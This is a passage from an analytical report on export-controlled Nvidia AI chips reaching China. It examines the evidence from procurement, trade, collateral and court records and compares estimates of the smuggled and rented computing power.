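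For its July 2026 study, The Wire China checked the more than 120 Chinese partner companies on the list against Chinese government procurement records held by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. At least 23 had won bids since 2022 from blacklisted or military-linked buyers. The Wire China counted a contract if the buyer was on the Entity List, was a subsidiary of a sanctioned defence contractor, or had its name removed from the record, which usually points to a sensitive state body. The buyers included a unit of the Chinese military and five of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that feed graduates into the defence industry. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000.

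The Wire China cautions that a procurement award identifies the winning bidder but does not prove that anything was delivered. It also notes that the records do not show that every deal included Nvidia products, although some tenders asked for Nvidia chips or for chips that matched their specifications. One of the partners, Shandong Yiran, said that none of its military contracts included Nvidia products.

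Even when an Nvidia product was delivered, the sale may have been lawful. Companies in China can sell some Nvidia goods to blacklisted universities if the goods were made outside the United States, fall below the performance limits and contain few controlled inputs. In 2023 analysts at Georgetown University counted at least 27 Nvidia products that could go to China without a licence. The study gives good reason to ask how Nvidia vets its partners, but it is weak evidence of diversion. It would be stronger if it also reported what share of other Chinese computer suppliers sell to the same buyers, since large universities regularly buy ordinary computers.

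One of the partners, Amax Information Technologies (Suzhou), belongs to a Taiwan-listed group that says its headquarters are in Fremont, California. The Suzhou company won more than 7 million yuan of contracts from four of the seven universities between 2023 and July 2026. The largest, for 3.25 million yuan, was for servers with chips that matched Nvidia's specifications. The records do not show whether Amax fulfilled the contracts.

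### Following the goods across borders

When ownership records are no longer useful, investigators turn to trade records. A typical entry gives the sender, the receiver, a description of the goods, their declared value and the date. It is good evidence that one named company shipped goods to another, and it may be the only public evidence when a chip goes from Malaysia or Vietnam to Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a controlled chip needs a licence to go there too.

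"Covert Compute", a September 2026 study by C4ADS, used such records in one part to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments included A100s and H100s, and two Hong Kong companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International, received most of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Profit New traded $8.7 million worth on a single day in March 2025. If that sum is part of the $13.4 million, as it appears to be, Profit New's trade that day accounts for about two thirds of the total, and the "consistent pattern" that C4ADS describes is based on many much smaller shipments.

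An earlier search supports part of the finding. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigations group, searched export data and found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060. Two of them, with 8 and 16 A100s, went from Etron, a Vietnamese company, to ELB International in July and October 2024. The two groups worked from similar data, so some shipments may be in both counts, and this earlier search is better treated as confirmation than as evidence of additional shipments.

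A trade record usually identifies the type of product but not the individual unit. In 2024 C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that had imported servers marked as containing restricted chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. The records suggest that the same servers went on to Beijing, but they do not prove it alone. Vietnam also has chip-testing plants, so a shipper can have a legitimate reason to send chips there.

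Several of the high-value shipments in C4ADS's data had no weight, freight or insurance figures, and their declared values were round numbers. Without weights, it is harder for an analyst to tell a crate of servers from a box of loose cards. The round values suggest that somebody guessed or made up the prices. If so, the $13.4 million figure, which relies on those declarations, may be inaccurate.

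The results also depend on which countries' data an investigator can get, and a shipment missing from the records searched may appear in others. The records of server shipments to Maginfra came mostly from Malaysia and Indonesia, according to The Indian Express. One reading of the trade data indicated that deliveries of advanced Nvidia chips to Megaspeed ended in late July 2025. A later New York Times investigation, republished as The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, found shipping records of more than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips going to the company over about the next eight months.

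### The sale that leaves no customs record

Customs and export licensing records don't cover the first sale in the route through a US company. When a distributor in California sells servers to a company in Texas, neither makes a customs declaration, and BIS receives no application because the sale needs no licence. The invoice stays in the two companies' files.

Outsiders learn about the sale if the servers later leave the country, if somebody with a duty to disclose mentions it, or if prosecutors obtain the paperwork. They learned about Aivres through its exports, so the $5.6 billion in its trade records leaves out anything it sold to customers inside the United States. They learned about RiCloud because its parent is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and a proposed customer announced the lease. A privately owned Chinese firm that bought the same servers and ran them in Texas might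 leave no public trace.

Lenovo's sales to Hao Global, the Texan shell company in the Gatekeeper case, became public only through the prosecution. The later part of the scheme did create export records, but an analyst searching them for "Nvidia" or "H100", or for shipments to China, would have found nothing because the smugglers had declared the goods as "adapters" bound for Canada.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that existing laws make it hard to collect detailed data on smuggling. It proposes adding a notification requirement for AI chips to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). How much this would help trace chips obtained through US-based companies would depend on whether sellers had to report sales to other American companies.

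### Working back from Chinese tenders

Chinese universities and other state bodies publish invitations to bid, and often the resulting contracts. Buying and selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so these buyers have no legal reason to hide a purchase. Their procurement records therefore identify the user, which trade records rarely do, and often give the stated purpose and the price.

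The other main part of C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* uses these records, covering contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In that time, universities and research institutions obtained at least 56 restricted chips worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 a chip. Buyers often listed the chips as a few lines in a large contract with many products and vendors. The sellers were often small regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. In one contract, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a communications management platform from a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

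Several other groups have searched the same kind of record. Reuters reviewed hundreds of tenders in 2024 (reported in The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers*) and 26 procurement and corporate records in 2026 (summarised in Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*). WireScreen examined military buyers in a report that Thubron describes in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*, and studied Tsinghua University, one of China's leading AI research centres, in *Deep Learning* (2026).

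| Search | Records examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, 2024 | More than 100,000 procurement documents | After the October 2022 rule | 12 state-affiliated buyers |
| Reuters, via The Straits Times | Hundreds of tenders | November 2023 to February 2024 | 10 buyers, 11 sellers |
| WireScreen, via Thubron | About 3,800 military records | 2019 to 2025 | About 500 attempts to obtain Nvidia products |
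| C4ADS, 2026 | University and institute contracts | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips |
| WireScreen | 54 Tsinghua records | November 2025 to May 2026 | Contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s |
| Reuters, via Financial Express | 26 procurement and corporate records | 2026 | Several buyers and renters, one of them with two H200s |

The last column mixes buyers, attempts, contracts and chips, so the results can't be added together or used to show a trend. Their common conclusion is that Chinese state institutions kept finding sellers of restricted Nvidia chips after each tightening of the rules.

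### Purchases that may not involve smuggling

A chip that appears in a Chinese contract may have entered China legally. Nvidia could sell A100s to most Chinese customers until October 2022 and H800s until late 2023, and resellers kept stocks of them. In 2024, Reuters could not determine whether the sellers it found were using stock from before the rules changed. Nvidia replied that the tenders specified products that were widely available before the restrictions, and Super Micro made a similar point about its servers.

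This explanation becomes less plausible with time. Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, bought a Super Micro server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. That was nearly three years after the ban, although the machine could have been second-hand. The explanation cannot apply to Blackwell chips, because shipping them to China without a licence has never been legal.

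It has been harder to tell whether an H200 in China was obtained legally since the US began to license some sales there in January 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University, also one of the Seven Sons, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000. The US would normally refuse a licence for a blacklisted university, but Financial Express notes that the procurement record does not show how the supplier got the chips or whether anybody broke US law.

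Consumer graphics cards can also inflate a count. WireScreen's Tsinghua study includes the RTX 5090, a gaming card, among "banned chips". C4ADS cites a Shanghai Maritime University tender for ten RTX 4090 gaming cards and two A800s, to operate a container terminal remotely. C4ADS treats the RTX 4090s as restricted hardware, but ten of them at a port are much weaker evidence of access to AI training hardware than a server full of H100s. The shipment data may be inflated in the same way, since it includes the AD102, a chip Nvidia uses in the RTX 4090.

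The university had not awarded that tender when C4ADS reviewed it, so it may have later changed or cancelled the order. It is unclear whether the 56 chips include these twelve. Another example, a contract for a Peking University hospital platform, lists an Nvidia network switch, a Dell storage unit and a Huawei server, but no Nvidia processor. WireScreen's military count includes failed attempts, and its period starts three years before the first broad chip rule.

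### Why C4ADS calls its totals an understatement

C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume of diverted chips, partly because the government records cover only about six months and the count includes only chips that a document mentions by name. The total therefore excludes a contract for an "AI server", even if the price suggests that the server contains controlled chips. C4ADS also argues that the problem must extend further if cases turn up in public records at all. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how much further.

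The count may also be low because tender databases cover only a fraction of purchases by Chinese state bodies, as Reuters found in an investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2024). Private companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which need far more computing power than a university department, do not have to buy through public tenders. Some records do not show the buyer's name. Sellers' names can also be removed. Beijing Asiacom, whose American subsidiary features in the Gatekeeper case, named the logistics company Shengda as a major supplier in its 2022 accounts but later redacted its suppliers' names, according to The Wire China.

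C4ADS is probably right about the total, even though it cannot show that every one of its 56 chips was smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates the national total, also treats documented cases as a minimum. Neither university contracts nor trade records can be scaled up to a total, because nobody knows whether they capture a tenth of the diverted chips or a thousandth.

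### Serial numbers in loan documents

The best recent evidence comes from loan collateral filings, which few people had thought to search. When a Chinese company borrows against its equipment, the lender files a description of the collateral. Zhao and colleagues reviewed hundreds of pages of these filings with China's central bank. The filings listed serial numbers for "AI high-performance servers" but did not mention Nvidia. The reporters looked up the numbers on the websites of the manufacturers, Super Micro and Gigabyte, and identified nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at companies connected to Alice Huang and her family.

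Bloomberg used the same technique on a Shanghai data centre linked to her. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data centre linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a company there pledged a server rack for a loan of 96 million yuan. In Gigabyte's warranty database, the serial number matched a rack that holds 72 Blackwell chips.

Unlike a typical tender or customs entry, a serial number identifies one machine. The warranty date can also rule out innocent explanations. For most of the Gigabyte servers with H100s or H200s, the warranty began between March 2024 and August 2025, too late for stock from before the ban and too early for the H200 licences of 2026. The filings do not show when the servers reached China or by what route.

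The manufacturer could often supply the missing link, since it knows who first bought the machine. In one case, a Chinese company pledged 193 servers in January 2025, and a person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that Dell had sold 22 of them, fitted with H800s, to Aperia Cloud Services in Singapore (Nairametrics, *Jensen Huang scandal*, 2026). Aperia denies wrongdoing, and Dell says it cut Aperia off in February 2025. Such evidence is uneven, as the pledge filing identified the chips in 52 Super Micro servers but not those in the remaining 119, which Gigabyte had made.

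Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the Blackwell rack. If the first buyer of such a machine were an American company, the manufacturer could reveal a domestic sale that no customs record contains. BIS and prosecutors can demand the buyer's name, but reporters can only ask for it.

### Court files

Criminal cases contain private material that public records lack, such as invoices, bank transfers, chat messages and false assurances to suppliers. They are the only source in which an outsider can follow a chip from a named American seller through a false declaration to a Chinese buyer. However, prosecutors often leave out the names of companies they have not charged. In the Gatekeeper papers, they did not name the courier or the Shenzhen buyer of the first shipment. Reporters then have to go back to company filings and website registrations to identify them.

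### Site visits and satellite images

A visit can show whether a company actually operates at its stated address. When the New York Times went to Maginfra's listed office, it found a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks, and the building's receptionists had not heard of the company, according to The Indian Express. At the address where Inspur had re-registered its main business after the blacklisting, a guard said few people worked there and the company was really based in the industrial park down the street. Many legitimate companies have empty registered offices, so an empty room proves little unless the company also claims to handle hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers.

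C4ADS also uses satellite imagery, according to Republic World's *Nvidia's Chips Reaching China*. An image can show whether a data centre stands at an address and roughly how much power and cooling equipment surrounds it. It cannot show which chips are inside, but analysts can use it to check trade records. Suppose a company has imported 500 racks that each draw 120 kilowatts. They need 60 megawatts before cooling, so a site with a 20-megawatt supply could run at most a third of them at once.

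A comparison like this made US officials suspicious of Megaspeed, whose import volume did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a mismatch can have innocent explanations, such as stock waiting for a building to open or space rented in another company's data centre. Even when the figures match, the chips may no longer be there, because smugglers have removed processors from servers after an inspection and left the machines in place.

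## How many chips in total: the estimates and why they differ

Documented cases give only a minimum, so analysts have to guess how much they have missed to reach a national total. Their ranges for the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 run from under 200,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Estimates of the share of China's AI computing power that is rented run from a fifth to two-fifths.

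### The unit and the four parts of a total

Analysts convert a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, by that of an Nvidia H100. An H200 counts as about 1, a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5, an A100 as about a third and an H20 as 0.15.

H100-equivalents measure capacity for training better than capacity for inference. The H20 has a low rating in this unit but a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, describes it as arguably better than the H100 at serving users. Spending is also a poor guide to computing power. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI converts to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, while the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro indictment convert to about 141,000.

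ChinaTalk's April article adds up every way that Chinese companies get computing power:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales of each Nvidia and AMD model |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Shipments by Huawei and nine smaller firms |
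| Rented computing power | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The two simulations use the Monte Carlo method. The analyst chooses a range of plausible values for each unknown, such as the number of smugglers. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case). The middle result becomes the central estimate. The spread of results reflects how unsure the analyst was about the inputs, but it doesn't account for the chance that the chosen ranges are wrong.

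A colleague at ChinaTalk estimated in a companion article how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two had not compared numbers beforehand, but the colleague concedes that both estimates may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

An official Chinese figure allows a looser check. According to a reader's comment under the April article, a government speech put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop (a quadrillion calculations a second) at 16-bit precision and two at 8-bit. The official figure therefore equals about 1.6 million H100s if the government used 16-bit precision, or about 800,000 if it used 8-bit. ChinaTalk's three categories of chips inside China add up to 1.8 million.

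### The CNAS estimate for 2024

Most later work builds on an estimate that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made for CNAS. In October 2023 they gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. By June 2025 they estimated that about 140,000 chips had been smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Grunewald and Fist drew on reports by six news outlets, including a report of a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, and on a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave quantities, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The listings are weak evidence because sellers can advertise stock they don't have, and several can advertise the same stock. Grunewald and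 Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

The estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The median estimate is that smuggling supplied 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

### Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, published its own model of chip smuggling in April 2026. Smuggled chips must be diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then resold in China, so the group estimated the amount diverted and the amount resold separately, then combined the two. The model excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

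The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000) account for about 90% of that total. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the at least 136,000 chips it imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites.

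Epoch AI then makes three adjustments:

- Some diverted chips may not have reached China. The model assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers did, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips.
- Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, so the model counts about 80% of the total, with a range of 61% to 94%.
- Most schemes probably go undetected. The model assumes that journalists and investigators have found 25% of smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. (A footnote gives the upper end as 60%.)

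The detection rate, or the share of all smuggling that the list captures, matters more than the other adjustments and can alone produce nearly the whole width of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. In a rough calculation, using the midpoints of the Super Micro and Megaspeed ranges cuts the list to about 190,000, and the 80% allowance for accuracy cuts it to about 152,000. If that is a quarter of all smuggling, the total is around 610,000. If it is a tenth, the total is 1.5 million, and if it is 80%, the total is 190,000.

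The 25% figure draws on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept in transit, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Tax evasion is also an imperfect comparison, because tax authorities receive returns from most of the people they police, whereas BIS has no record of domestic chip sales.

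Using a single detection rate is also awkward because two cases dominate the list. If investigators have found a quarter of the total, about 460,000 H100-equivalents remain undiscovered. Moving that many would take three more schemes the size of Super Micro's, or more than 200 the size of Hao Global's. Large schemes are presumably easier to find, so the undiscovered chips are more likely to have moved through many small ones.

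The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell controlled chips. Epoch AI estimates 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The middle of those 2024 ranges gives about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips, though a few very large sellers could push the total much higher. The model allows for even larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US restricted the H20 and one company reportedly sold nearly $400 million worth of chips. It then scales up the result, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves.

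The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages random draws from the resale and diversion estimates, giving more weight to diversion because that estimate is based on indictments with specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is closer to the resale estimate, even though the diversion estimate has more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values that pulls the average up. Averaging also narrows the range, since an extreme draw from one distribution is usually combined with an ordinary draw from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, and they may not be, because several cases appear on both lists.

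Epoch AI says undetected smuggling is a major reason its range is wide, and that the evidence doesn't allow a confident choice between a 10% and an 80% detection rate.

### How far the smuggling estimates agree

Epoch AI sets its results beside the earlier ones:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
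| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

The estimates differ by about a quarter to a third in chip count and by more than half in H100-equivalents, so much of the gap in H100-equivalents comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% were from the H100 and H200 generation and CNAS assumes about 67%, with older A100s making up the rest. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

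ChinaTalk also counts the 140,000 chips that CNAS estimated for 2024 as 140,000 H100-equivalents in its cumulative figure of 452,000, although the mix of chips CNAS assumed comes to only about 103,000.

These estimates share methods and evidence, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate for 2024 as its starting point for 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model for the resale part of its own. All three rely on much the same news reports and indictments. A single new case can change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro indictment appeared.

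### Rented computing power: a fifth, a quarter or two-fifths

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling about 22%, according to Mint. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the same study, gives China's total as about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, counting Chinese-made, legally imported, smuggled and rented chips. About 1 million of these are rented.

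In December 2026, Miller wrote that rented chips made up a fifth of China's total and would make up perhaps a third the next year, citing unnamed "credible estimates". The Institute for Progress forecasts that China will have 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, 2.8 million of them rented. That is 32%, and the institute's current figures give 22%, so Miller is probably repeating its estimate.

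The two-fifths figure comes from ChinaTalk's introduction to a podcast in mid-November 2026. It seems to be the April estimate of 1.03 million out of 2.8 million, or 37%, rounded up. About a week later, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered the estimate to a fifth.

| Estimate | Date | Rented H100-equivalents | Total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
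| ChinaTalk, first model | April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 37% |
| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | About 1 million | 4.6 million | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 6 million (implied) | A fifth |
| Miller | December 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | A fifth |

All three estimates that give a quantity put rented computing power at 1 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Its share fell because the total roughly doubled. Some of that growth is real, and the rest may come from ChinaTalk's new model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Huawei is expected to supply 1.6 million chips this year. If they perform like its Ascend 910C, which ChinaTalk's April figures rate at about 0.77 of an H100, they would add 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies also bought more than a million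 Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year.

Rentals have grown too, which suggests that ChinaTalk's April estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents was too high. By ChinaTalk's count, data centres with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If the total in November was 1.2 million, China would have rented only about half a million at the start of the year.

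ChinaTalk also puts the share of rented chips at one third, but only of "frontier-usable" computing power. This category counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which a company needs to train the most advanced models. Rented chips make up more of it than of the total because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

Evidence on how much compute Chinese companies rent is weak. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with a figure near the low end likely if news reports are accurate. The upper bound is roughly what would be left for China to rent after subtracting US labs' share, and there is no evidence that Chinese companies use anything close to that much.

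Estimates of the smuggled share can also be compared only if they use the same total. Epoch AI says its 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are roughly a third of China's computing power, but its total leaves out rented chips. If that figure replaces the smuggling estimate in ChinaTalk's April table, the share is about 22%. The Institute for Progress also estimates 22% for 2026, but its total is larger, so its share comes to about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's count and the Institute's can both be right only if smugglers have moved about 350,000 more since the end of 2025.

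### Licensed H200s

Since January 2026, the US has allowed companies to apply to sell the H200 to China, but licences and orders are a poor measure of how many chips are in use there. CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong warehouses in November because Beijing had not let them into the mainland. Several large internet companies had received permission for about 10,000 each.

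An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the warehouses held more than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's April table and nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. If Beijing released the chips, the smuggled share of China's computing power would fall even if smuggling did not change. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says Beijing told companies to hold off on buying H200s to protect China's own chip industry.

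Applications are an even less direct measure of chips in use. ChinaTalk, citing a disclosure by the US House of Representatives, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad.

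### Checking the totals against sales and customs data

A top-down check starts with Nvidia's sales and looks for chips that nobody can account for. Nvidia publishes its revenue by country, but it can count a sale to a Chinese-owned company in San Jose as American.

Suppose Nvidia sells chips to Aivres, which builds them into servers and ships them to Malaysia. Nvidia used to sort revenue by billing address, so the sale would have counted as American. It now sorts by headquarters, so the sale counts as American if Nvidia treats Aivres as an independent company and Chinese if it attributes the sale to Inspur. Neither method counts the sale under Malaysia, where the chips are.

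A more basic weakness of subtraction is that smuggled chips are a small share of the total. The world's leading chip designers had supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents by April 2026, according to Epoch AI data cited by ChinaTalk, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is about 3% of that. An analyst who added up every known data centre and was wrong by 3% could miss all the smuggled chips or estimate twice as many as there are.

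Customs data allow a narrower check, since the exporting and importing countries should both record a shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian records of servers sent from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

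The explanation is plausible because importing controlled chips does not break Chinese law, so smugglers have little reason to lie when the chips arrive in China. But countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods in transit or different product codes, and not every server contains AI chips. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require permits for AI chip exports, which gives the explanation some further support.

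This $3 billion is unrelated to the more than $3 billion of Nvidia equipment that Aivres sent from the United States to Southeast Asia.

### Turning $3 billion of servers into chips

The Aivres figure comes from trade records, which list declared values but seldom the number of chips. Converting it to H100 equivalents means dividing the declared value by the price of a server, multiplying by the number of chips in each server, then multiplying by each chip's computing power relative to an H100.

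If all $3 billion went on eight-chip Blackwell servers at $400,000 each, it would have bought 7,500 servers containing 60,000 chips. That is equivalent to 150,000 H100s, at 2.5 per chip. The $400,000 price comes from RiCloud's proposed lease, so it is only a rough guide to what Aivres charged.

| Server | Assumed price | Servers | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Blackwells | $400,000 | 7,500 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
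| Eight Blackwells, higher price | $600,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Eight Blackwells, lower price | $272,000 | 11,000 | 88,000 | 220,000 |
| Rack of 72 Blackwells | $5 million | 600 | 43,200 | 108,000 |
| Eight H100s | $200,000 | 15,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

Tom's Hardware gives $600,000 as the international price of a B300 "rack", by which it presumably means an eight-chip server. The $272,000 and $200,000 prices are calculated from the chip counts and dollar values in Epoch AI's case list. The rack price of about $5 million is calculated from Aolani's plan to buy 500 racks for about $2.5 billion.

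Even if the $3 billion figure is correct, the estimated number of chips varies by a factor of more than two. The H100 servers contain twice as many chips as the servers in the first row but provide less computing power, so chip counts are nearly useless for comparison unless they specify the chip model.

The result also depends on other assumptions. Chris McGuire counts each of the most advanced Blackwells as 4 H100s instead of 2.5, which would raise the first row from 150,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents. If a quarter of the money went on networking equipment, the 150,000 would fall to about 112,000.

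The worst mistake would be to convert dollars into chips at a Chinese street price. Tom's Hardware reports that a B300 server recently sold for $2.8 million in China. At that price, $3 billion buys only about 1,070 servers, or 21,000 H100-equivalents. Street prices also change quickly. CNews reports that a server with eight H200s cost about 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland in October 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. Anyone who estimates chip numbers from the dollar value of smuggled goods therefore needs to state where and when the seller set the price.

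An estimate of 150,000 H100-equivalents would be nearly a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. The two figures can't simply be added, because the servers went to Southeast Asia and many may still be there, running jobs for Chinese tenants.

### Counting the same chip twice

Estimates of smuggled chips and of rented computing power can include the same chips. Epoch AI treats up to 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips as possibly smuggled because Nvidia did not find them at the company's sites. An analyst who estimates rented computing power from Megaspeed's imports would count those chips as capacity in Malaysia. Adding the two estimates would count them twice unless the analyst first decides where they are.

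The diversion and resale sides of Epoch AI's model overlap by design, so Epoch AI averages them to avoid counting the same servers twice. The servers that the Financial Times saw on sale in China in mid-2025 may be some of those in the Super Micro indictment, since Super Micro machines were popular with the resellers. Adding the $2.5 billion in the indictment to the $1 billion that the Financial Times reported could therefore count some servers twice.

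A chip that passes through Hong Kong can be counted as both licensed and smuggled. A licensed H200 in a warehouse there already counts as a legal export to China. According to CNews, small numbers of Nvidia chips have reached the mainland through intermediaries and roundabout routes. If a licensed H200 crossed that way, an analyst working from American licences would count it as a legal import, while a reporter who found it on sale in Shenzhen might call it smuggled.

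Estimates that count contracts can include chips that do not exist yet. Tencent had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia, but ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled the lease in early November 2026. An estimate of rented computing power that included this contract would now be too high.

The line between Chinese-made and illegally obtained chips is also unclear. ChinaTalk's April table counts Huawei's chips, about 700,000 of its 904,000 H100-equivalents, as domestic production. CNAS notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was under investigation for its role in making chips for Huawei. If TSMC made some of these chips in breach of the controls, they should be counted as circumvention instead, which would lower the domestic share.

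### How many chips came through companies in the United States

None of these estimates separately counts the chips that passed through US intermediaries, meaning companies registered in the United States that buy controlled chips and pass on the hardware or access to it. Epoch AI's case list allows a rough calculation, but the result depends almost entirely on which companies count as US intermediaries.

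ALX Solutions, Janford Realtor and Hao Global bought hardware in the United States and allegedly smuggled it out. They account for about 3,500 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list, or just over 1%. Megaspeed's suppliers included Aivres, an American company, so adding Megaspeed's missing chips raises the share to as much as 41%. Including Super Micro, another American company that resells Nvidia chips, raises it to about 91%.

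Even the lowest figure is out of date, because Epoch AI published the list six months before agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer. His alleged shipments were worth more than $300 million. At $25,000 a chip, that would be about 12,000 H100s, more than three times the total for the three smaller companies. Some of the chips were weaker A100s, so the real figure is probably lower.

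The list also does not cover chips that stayed in the United States. ChinaTalk's April estimate of rented computing power includes a range for American data centres, but the article does not give it as a separate total. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

A proper estimate would need to track individual chips from their first buyer onward. Nvidia and the server makers could supply each chip's serial number, its first buyer and that buyer's ultimate owner. CNAS's proposed notification requirement could add later transfers, if it covered those between American companies. CNAS also suggests software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. Matching those location checks to the first buyers would show what proportion of the chips sold to US intermediaries had since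 gone missing.

Counting rented chips would require data on who rents them. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. Such records, if they also covered resellers' customers, would let analysts estimate how much computing power Chinese companies use inside the United States.

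## Is circumvention routine? The FDD's analysis and the replies

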